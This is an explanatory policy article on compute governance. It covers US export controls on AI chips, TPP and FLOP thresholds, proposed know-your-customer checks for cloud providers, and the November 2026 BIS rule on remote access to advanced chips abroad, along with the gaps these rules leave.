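# Know-your-customer and hardware-tracking rules for AI compute: what they catch and what they miss

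## Why computing power is checked, and how it is counted

In AI policy, compute means the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, whether they own or rent the machines. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Since 2022, governments have written rules on who may buy those chips, who may rent time on them and where the chips may go, with the United States well ahead.

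Such rules need a way to find out who has the chips. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, an idea borrowed from banking, requires a seller or provider to establish who its customer is, who owns the customer and, in stricter forms, what the purchase is for. Hardware tracking builds a check into the chip, so that an exporter or regulator can confirm after the sale which country the chip is in. More ambitious designs would also record what the chip computes.

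### Why chips, and not data or code

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and a government could in principle try to police any of them. The standard case for choosing compute comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. It rests on four properties. Large-scale training is detectable, because it needs a big data center that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable: a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, whereas anyone who has a dataset or a piece of code can copy it and still have the original. Chips are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. And few firms make them. The paper rates each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on all four:

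| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but the broad pattern is hard to dispute. The United States included an export control on trained models themselves in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The government never enforced the rule and formally removed it in November 2026, including the control on model weights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

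The rating for concentration is probably the most outdated. Sastry and colleagues cite market shares from 2020 to 2023: the Dutch company ASML made all the machines for the most advanced kind of chip printing, Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market in designing graphics processors for data centers. Since then, China has built up its own supply. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, passed on a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site using only Chinese-made chips. So the supply chain may still be narrow, but US law no longer reaches all of it.

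Large computing clusters leave records that make them easier to detect. The chips that large developers buy sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and assembling thousands of them leaves behind orders, power contracts and building permits. But the largest systems have begun to outgrow single buildings. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips across several data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on the networks to join them. Inspectors may therefore have to look for several large sites instead of one enormous one.

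The harm comes from use, but the checks apply to training because it is still done on a large scale and in few places. Sastry and colleagues argue that one copy of a finished model runs on comparatively little compute, so finding every copy is close to hopeless once a thief or a publisher has spread it around. Some dangers also do not depend on wide deployment. A single user who gets the design of a pathogen from a model can share the design, and then it hardly matters how many other people were running the model.

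The paper acknowledges that the argument has a limit, because small specialised models can be dangerous too and checks on compute will tend to miss them. It still recommends leaving small-scale computing out of any scheme, largely to protect privacy. Checks on compute therefore tend to be designed with a minimum amount of computing below which they don't apply. Much of what escapes them is either below that threshold or made up of pieces that are each below it.

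### Two aims

The rules have two aims that are easily confused. One is to keep advanced chips, and the computing power they supply, from certain countries. The other is to let governments know about very large training runs anywhere, including at home.

Most of the law in force on chips serves the first aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, introduced the first controls on AI chips in October 2022. When it tightened them a year later, it said the purpose was to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The controls are strictest for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China, Russia and Iran. Since then the controls have become looser in some ways and stricter in others, but their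 aim has stayed the same. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Ten months later, another rule extended the controls to rented computing power.

The main US measure for the second aim was an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report very large training runs to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The remaining rules, mainly the EU's AI Act and some US state laws, place duties on model developers and rely on them to count their own compute.

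The difference matters in judging whether a check works, because a gap that defeats one aim can be irrelevant to the other. A US company that trains the world's largest model at a site in Tennessee is not subject to export controls, because it exports nothing. A company with its headquarters in China needs a licence for a hundred of the same chips in a third country, even though a hundred chips could not train a leading model in any useful time.

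### Three places to put a check

A check can sit at the sale of a chip, at the rental of its computing power, or in the chip itself.

Checks at the sale are the oldest of these and are backed by the most law. The exporter identifies the buyer and, where the rules require it, applies for a licence. These checks largely end when the goods arrive, so they do not by themselves reveal diversion, the later movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user that the rules forbid.

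US export law long did not cover the rental of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. A company that could not lawfully buy a chip could therefore pay to use the same chip remotely in someone else's data center. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of that gap and describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" on sales. A check on rentals depends on the cloud provider, the company that rents out the machines, and does not cover developers that own their chips.

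A check built into the chip would keep working after the sale, whoever held the hardware. The simplest version confirms the chip's location. Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger ones, such as a physical limit on how many chips can connect to each other, or a mechanism that lets an authority disable a chip remotely. The weakness of all these checks is that they cover only the chips that contain them.

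### Counting operations: FLOP, TPP and aggregate TPP

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Popular writing often uses "FLOPS" for both the total and the speed.

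Export law has its own measure of a chip's speed, total processing performance or TPP. The definition in the 2023 rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the step that neural networks repeat most. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count that step as two operations. In practice, then, one multiplies the datasheet's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

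The rule multiplies operations per second by bit length because a chip can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. A count of operations alone would make the same chip look twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. In the rule's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's modes give different results, the highest one counts. The rule ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for sparse matrices, which are grids of numbers in which many entries are zero.

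A TPP of 4,800 is the main licensing threshold in the 2023 text. A second test covers smaller chips that pack a lot of computing power into little silicon. It applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. A lower tier of control covers some chips that fall below both thresholds. Nvidia's H100, the data-center chip usually used for comparison, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold.

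Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips. Applicants for a US export licence must state it for each item, adding up the TPP of every integrated circuit, under the instructions in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations as of August 2026. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million. The November 2026 rule on rentals applies above 12 million, at one data center or several linked ones, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

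Aggregate TPP is a crude measure because it doesn't account for memory or the speed of the links between chips, and a training run depends heavily on both. A thousand H100s in a warehouse have the same aggregate TPP as a thousand in a working cluster. This simplicity is arguably useful to a licensing officer, who can calculate the number directly from a packing list and a datasheet.

### From chips to a training run

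To get from hardware to a training run one needs two more quantities, time and efficiency:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

The share is always below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, much of it from other chips. At 40%, a reasonable figure, one H100 running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) does 989 trillion × 0.40 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1e21 FLOP (31 followed by 20 zeros). Reaching 1e26 FLOP, a threshold in several laws, would take about 32,500 H100s running for the same 90 days.

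These inputs can vary. If the share drops to 30%, the same run needs some 43,000 chips. If the developer is instead willing to wait 180 days, it needs about 16,000. Newer hardware can also reduce the number. Nvidia trained a large model of its own on 12,288 of its GB300 chips and reported achieving 1,060 trillion FLOP per second on each, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At that rate, the chips would perform almost exactly 1e26 FLOP in 90 days, with well under half the number of chips. The figure is Nvidia's own, and the article doesn't give the bit length of the numbers used, so part of the gain may come from shorter numbers. Efficiency also depends on the job. In the same article, speed per chip on the same model fell from 1,258 to 883 trillion FLOP per second when Nvidia lengthened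 the text sequences in training from 8,000 tokens (word fragments) to a million.

### A threshold on hardware and a threshold on a run

A TPP threshold applies to what machines could do, while a threshold in FLOP applies to the computation somebody did with them. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the two and point out that they can work together, because a cluster's specifications show whether it could carry out a run of a given size.

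The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. The 2023 US order used a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, as do later state laws, including California's 2025 law. At 40% of peak, the thousand H100s from the earlier example would need nearly ten months to reach the European threshold and about eight years to reach the American one. A group of chips can therefore be well over a hardware threshold even if no training run on it comes close to a training-compute threshold.

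Thresholds on hardware and thresholds on a training run also differ in who can check them and when. An official can apply a hardware threshold before anyone switches a machine on, but it does not distinguish training a model from serving a chatbot or forecasting the weather. A threshold on a run targets the activity that regulators care about, regardless of nationality or location, but the evidence is in the developer's own logs and the total is not final until the run ends. A total in FLOP also does not measure danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it as an initial filter and discusses alternatives such as risk estimates and direct tests of what a model can do. The compute needed for a given capability also falls as training methods improve, so a fixed threshold covers less over time.

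Leading developers passed both thresholds some time ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. This is an outside estimate, but it would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below the American threshold, and fifty times too high for the European one. Under the assumptions used above, that much compute would require about 160,000 H100s running for 90 days.

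Newer systems are even larger. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German report on a round of hardware benchmarks, lists 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 440,000 GB300s in SpaceX's Colossus 2 system. If the GB300s alone worked on one run at the per-chip speed Nvidia reported for its much smaller cluster, which is a generous assumption, they would pass 1e26 FLOP in about two and a half days.

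## Identity checks on cloud customers

Many AI developers rent their chips instead of buying them. Cloud providers bill for the time, so they already know roughly how much computing each customer buys. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the $180 billion world market for rented servers and storage (infrastructure as a service), according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). Requiring a handful of firms to check identities could therefore cover a large share of customers.

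The model for such a duty comes from banking. US law requires a bank to identify its customers and the people who ultimately own or control them (the beneficial owners), to look harder at customers it considers risky, to monitor accounts and to report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Microsoft called for similar rules for AI in 2023, and later that year *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a detailed scheme.

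### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim propose a compute threshold so that the checks don't affect ordinary cloud customers. The government would work with AI experts and cloud providers to set the threshold, measured in total operations. They suggest starting at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023, so that only a handful of models would have counted. The government would review the threshold regularly. It might lower it if better training methods achieved the same capability with less compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models.

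A provider bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate a customer's total compute without seeing any code or data. If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed, as assumed earlier, 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At full speed it would take only 28 million, and because the provider doesn't know what share of the peak a customer achieves, a cautious provider would have to use the lower figure. Chip-hours can also overstate the size of a training run, because developing a model may take two to four times the compute of the final run, as Egan and Heim note.

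Timing is also a problem, because a customer's total compute builds up as it works. Egan and Heim reply that orders this large cost tens of millions of dollars and usually involve the provider's sales staff, who therefore know about them in advance. For open-ended rentals, they propose warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cutting off any customer that reaches it without passing the check. They expect few borderline cases because they think most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, but they offer no usage data to support this.

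Above the threshold, the provider would have to collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and lists of directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also need dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. Egan and Heim follow FinCEN in defining a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing is for, and find out whether the customer plans to rent it to others.

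The stated purpose is the hardest of these to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's data, and it is also technically difficult to distinguish training from other work by usage data alone.

The provider would keep records of whom it had served or refused, and it would report customers that fit a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Egan and Heim suggest several possible signs:

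- the customer is on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods
- its owners, board or managers have strong ties to a country of concern
- the source of its money is unclear
- it asks for far more compute than developers typically use for the leading models of the day

Finally, the government could order a provider to pause or end service. Egan and Heim would have a new unit in the Commerce Department run the scheme, backed by fines and perhaps by rewards for whistleblowers. They also want an export rule barring providers from supplying above-threshold compute to organisations on the Entity List without a licence, since without such a rule the scheme would mostly produce information.

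### Why rental allows finer control than sale

Two months later the same authors sent BIS a comment on its chip controls. In it Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, compared what a government can control when a company sells a chip abroad and when it rents out the chip's computing power:

| What the government wants to control | Chip sold abroad | Computing power rented out |
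|---|---|---|
| Which country gets access | The first destination, but not later resale | Possible, if the provider checks its users |
| Who uses it | Only at the point of sale | Possible throughout, through identity checks |
| What they use it for | No control after the sale | Partial, because the volume of use indicates the scale of a project |
| Changing or stopping the use | No control after the sale | Possible at any time |

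The argument is that a chip's owner can use its computing power for years, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer who rents it. A few chips in China would not matter much, but a buyer can pool many small purchases into a large cluster that the US government can neither see nor switch off. A cloud provider could allow a customer's small project and refuse a large one.

Heim and Egan therefore concluded that the United States should not bar whole countries from renting large amounts of compute, at least not yet. They argued that American providers would lose business under a ban, that China would have another reason to build its own supply, and that the government could always cut off access later if a serious danger appeared. That last argument seems to me weaker than the rest.

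Cutting off a customer stops further computing but does not recover a model the customer has already trained and downloaded. If a training run takes 90 days, a cutoff on day 80 stops the run before it finishes, but by day 91 a cutoff achieves almost nothing.

### Attempts to make it law

The first US attempt at these checks targeted hackers and had little to do with AI. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains in its background section that attackers rented American servers, used them for theft or espionage, and moved to new ones before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might keep no record of their identities.

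Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. According to Allison and Triolo, the effort then stalled as the industry pushed back. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 revived it and added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models. In January 2024 Commerce published a proposal that covered both orders.

The proposal would have required providers to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses from foreign customers, identify the beneficial owners of the accounts, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have had one year from the final rule to set this up, according to Mondaq (2024).

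A provider would have had to file a separate report when it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. According to Allison and Triolo, the report would have included the expected amount of compute, the start and completion dates, information about the model, and the customer's security practices, including any past breaches. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later. In *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Morrison Foerster thought the wording could cover every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose.

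The proposal also let Commerce restrict or prohibit accounts after an investigation. It could do so if a foreign country had a significant number of people using American cloud services for cyberattacks or reselling them for that use, or if a particular foreign person had shown a pattern of doing either.

Egan and Heim wanted thorough checks on a few very large customers, whether foreign or American, while Commerce proposed to identify foreign customers of every size and no American ones. Egan and Heim had also suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks on all customers and full checks on those above the threshold.

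Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule or formally withdrawn it. A March 2026 presidential notice (Federal Register, 2026) lists the 2021 order among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency over cyberattacks. It records the revocation of the 2023 order but not of the 2021 order. The instruction to identify foreign customers therefore seems to stand, but the instruction to report their AI training no longer applies.

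No US rule appears to require cloud providers to verify the identity of domestic customers. Sanctions law gives providers a reason to screen names, but screening a name doesn't verify who the customer is. The newer duties concern foreign access. One condition in the January 2026 rule on chips bound for China, published in the Federal Register, is that the recipient screens remote users. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters are expected to keep records of foreign data centers' customer checks, according to the National Law Review.

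California came closest to covering domestic customers with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have put duties on operators of large computing clusters whenever a customer, foreign or domestic, used enough compute to train a model that took more than 1e26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator would have had to learn the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

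SB 1047 defined a cluster as machines with a combined peak of at least 1e20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. But about 32,500 H100s can complete a run of 1e26 FLOP in 90 days, so a customer could have trained a covered model on too few machines for the cluster duties to apply. Newsom objected more broadly that a law focused on the largest models could give false assurance, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. California's 2025 law on AI developers left out the cluster duties.

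### The record in banking

Identity checks in banking are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial firms spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, though these figures include much more than identity checks. A cloud scheme limited to a few dozen customers would cost a tiny fraction of that. The 2024 proposal would have come closer to the banking model because it covered foreign customers of every size.

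Most of the suspicious-activity alerts that banks review don't result in a report to the authorities. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, 19 US financial institutions said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the institutions that tracked law enforcement follow-ups, the median share of reports that led to one was 4%. A report can be useful without a follow-up, and the banks had an interest in showing that the system was wasteful, but the figures suggest that each useful lead takes a great deal of work.

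Enforcement matters at least as much as the text of the law. US regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, and reporting rose sharply, as did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to split larger sums, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim expect some compute customers to do the same by dividing large projects among accounts or providers.

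Shell companies are a harder problem, because their paperwork can be genuine and still hide the owner. For their 2012 study *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. The study did not test banks, but a bank or cloud provider that checks a corporate customer depends on the records these firms create.

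A US rule due to start in January 2024 required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, and Egan and Heim hoped it would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a cloud provider checking an American shell company would get less help from official records than Egan and Heim had hoped.

The comparison with banking is in some ways too pessimistic. A bank has millions of customers, while a cloud provider might have only a few buying enough compute for a leading model, and it could investigate each of them properly. Egan and Heim suggest that government staff could also make spot checks. But cloud providers lack an intelligence-sharing network like banking's Egmont Group, through which 166 national financial-intelligence units exchange information. American cloud providers that compared customer lists might violate antitrust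 law. Egan and Heim propose official guidance on what providers may share, along with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

### Privacy, cost and lost trade

Other governments have reason to dislike a system in which American companies report on foreign citizens to the US government. Allison and Triolo compare it with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law on access to data held abroad, which caused a backlash in France. A group of French AI experts had already warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could slow other countries' AI development.

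Egan and Heim reply that their scheme relies on billing data and does not inspect the customer's code or data. This is a fair answer for a scheme limited to the largest customers, although the home addresses and identity numbers of owners are still sensitive. It is much less convincing for the 2024 proposal, which covered ordinary foreign accounts and included questions about security practices for those training large models. Allison and Triolo suggest instead that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information, and that American providers only confirm that the developers have reported.

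American businesses objected mainly to the cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that even Microsoft, which had supported such checks for advanced AI, asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". The proposal's breadth was part of the problem. According to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, its definition of cloud services included proxy services and the systems that translate website names into network addresses, neither of which can train a model.

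The proposal had already made some allowance for cost, after similar complaints in the 2021 comments. Its standards took account of a provider's size and risk, and providers with good programs against abuse could apply for exemptions. Egan and Heim reply that a high threshold affects only providers large enough to bear the cost. This may become less true over time. At the speed Nvidia reported for its newest chips, a provider with about 12,000 of them could host a run of 1e26 FLOP in three months, so smaller firms would gradually fall under the rule unless the government raised the threshold.

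Customers might also leave for foreign clouds. Some commenters on the 2021 order raised this concern about the government's power to block accounts, and Egan and Heim accept that checks imposed by the United States alone could drive business to less regulated countries. They recommend setting common standards with allies and, if necessary, threatening to withhold American chips from those that refuse. That threat is credible only while foreign providers need American chips, and it does little against a Chinese provider that uses Chinese ones.

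### Developers that own their data centers

A company that trains a model on its own machines has no cloud provider to check it. Customer checks can therefore miss the largest training runs, because some of the biggest training systems, such as SpaceX's Colossus 2, belong to the companies that develop the models. This gap matters less for export controls, since a foreign developer still has to acquire the chips. It is probably the most serious weakness of customer checks for a government that wants to know about every very large run.

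Egan and Heim saw the problem and suggested broadening the definition of "compute provider". Large technology companies would monitor their own compute use and keep the kind of records cloud providers keep on their customers, and the scheme might also cover hardware suppliers. They thought this would probably need new legal authority, because the 2021 order covers only cloud services, and they left the details to further research.

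The other approach is to put duties on developers directly, wherever they train their models. The 2023 order did this until it was revoked. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released in June 2026, would do so again. Its main requirements are that the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

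Unlike self-monitoring, audits would involve an outsider. But an auditor has to know that a developer exists and is large enough to require an audit. If the company trains in its own data centers, there are also no cloud invoices to check against what the company reports. The nearest independent evidence is the record of who bought the chips.

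## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad

The newest US rule on rented computing power, BIS's interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", applies to anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center abroad. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have had to find out whom the data center will serve, and they need a licence if enough of the computing power will go to companies from China or certain other countries. An interim final rule takes effect at once and the agency accepts comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

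### The gap between buying and renting

Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence for advanced chips that go to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the "listed countries" below), even if the company's own site is in a third country. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied.

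BIS previously read its rules as requiring no licence to rent the same chips. It took that view in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Trade patterns suggest that many Chinese companies rented chips abroad instead of buying them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China, according to the National Law Review (2026). The article links the rise to data centers that served Chinese customers, but adds that some of the chips probably went on to China illegally. These data centers also have other customers, so import totals alone don't measure how much computing power Chinese companies rented.

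The rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the rule's term for AI.) The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries with a heightened risk of diversion, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

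### What section 744.24 covers

The new control on data centers is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It applies to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It covers the chips in category 3A090 of the US control list, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers and servers in category 4A090 that contain those chips. It also covers related software and technology, and products listed under other headings, such as encryption, that contain the controlled chips or perform like them. No licence exceptions are available, and BIS decides applications case by case.

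A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the goods are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of the 22 countries in Group D:5. The rule refers to companies in the plural, and WilmerHale describes the count as the access that such companies receive at a data center, so the natural reading is that everything the data center supplies to them is added together. If ten Chinese customers each rented 100 H100s, the data center would exceed the threshold with a total of 15.8 million TPP, although each customer would account for only about 1.6 million.

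BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which are sites on a network that share resources and balance workloads as a single system. The links can be physical or digital. This could cover much of the cloud industry, because large providers routinely move work between sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider isolating the machines that serve customers from listed countries. It also lists the method of adding up computing power among the main points companies should comment on.

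The words "to or for" extend the control beyond direct customers. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble to the rule also covers a data center whose customer has no tie to a listed country but trains models for a company that has one, takes part in such training, or supplies such a company with models. The last case is potentially very broad. If a Singaporean start-up rented 800 H100s, trained a model and sold access to a firm in Shenzhen, the supplier of the chips could need a licence under the preamble's wording, even though the Shenzhen firm never had access to the chips.

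A data center might also buy chips for local customers and rent them to a Chinese company a year later, which ordinary checks at the sale would miss. The National Law Review explains that section 744.24 treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, so the owner, operator or other party making the change must get a licence. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale adds that American companies get no exemption for the data centers they run abroad.

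Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the restriction either. US export rules do not normally cover a foreign-made product if its share of controlled American content is small enough. Section 744.24 removes that allowance when the party sending the product on has knowledge that someone will put it to the restricted use.

### What the seller has to find out

Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows, and export law defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier could otherwise protect itself by asking no questions. A note to section 744.24 therefore sets out what BIS expects of a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge.

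The supplier must obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether persons from a listed country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center will not or cannot answer, that is a red flag, which counts as knowledge unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead. The National Law Review describes this as due diligence "two layers deep", because the supplier has to know its customer's customers.

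Suppliers also have a continuing duty to warn. When a sale does not need a licence, the supplier must tell the recipient that later use above the threshold for companies from listed countries will require one, and that whoever makes the change must obtain it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS can also tell a company directly that it needs a licence for specified goods going to particular recipients or places.

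Lawyers disagree about which customers the licence requirement covers. The licence test in the text refers to headquarters and ultimate parents, but the required checks are about ownership and control. According to Holland & Knight, the note appears to extend "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day goes further, describing the restricted group as entities located or headquartered in a listed country, or owned or controlled by persons from one. Suppose a Chinese investor holds 30% of a Singaporean company and can veto its main decisions. The supplier has to learn about the stake, but only on the broad reading might it need a licence because of it.

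These duties give the United States customer checks at foreign data centers that it does not regulate directly. A Malaysian operator may have no American license or office to lose, but if it refuses to identify its customers, its suppliers will find it hard to sell it more chips. In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter treatment under the export rules and limits on the companies involved. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose by refusing to identify its customers than one that wants to keep growing, although a change of use would still require a license.

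However, the chip supplier gets this information second-hand from the data center, which relies on company records and what its customers tell it. The study *Global Shell Games* found that some firms readily set up companies without proper identification, and asking more questions along the chain does not correct a false answer from a customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) also warns that data center operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need about their customers' customers.

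### Recommender systems and existing customers

The data center control has one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or picks the next video on a social network. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception applies only if the computing power goes solely to tools designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. An exporter using the exception must report the arrangement to BIS online.

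This is also the only place where section 744.24 distinguishes between kinds of work. The condition is strict as written but hard to verify, because chips that rank videos can train a language model at other times, and a supplier several steps removed from the customer has little way of knowing whether they do.

Data centers that provided "significant" computing power to companies from listed countries before the rule's publication must obtain a licence within 90 days of its effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period.

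The 90-day provision is one of the least clear parts of the rule. WilmerHale notes that it does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift or specifically define "significant", although BIS appears to mean the threshold of 12 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. The stated penalty concerns future exports, so its effect again depends on how much the operator needs new American chips.

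### How much hardware 12 million TPP is

BIS did not translate the threshold into machines. The National Law Review did so from manufacturers' figures:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
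| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The new threshold is small by industry standards. The 758 H100s fill 95 eight-chip servers, which draw about one megawatt at roughly 10 kilowatts each. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above ten megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new figure, though that allowance applied to shipments and the new threshold applies to access.

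What could a customer just below the line train? At 40% of peak, 757 H100s running for 90 days would do:

757 × 989.5 trillion × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3e24 FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2e25 FLOP, and the same 757 chips would need a little over two years to do that much. They would need about 53 years to do the 5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

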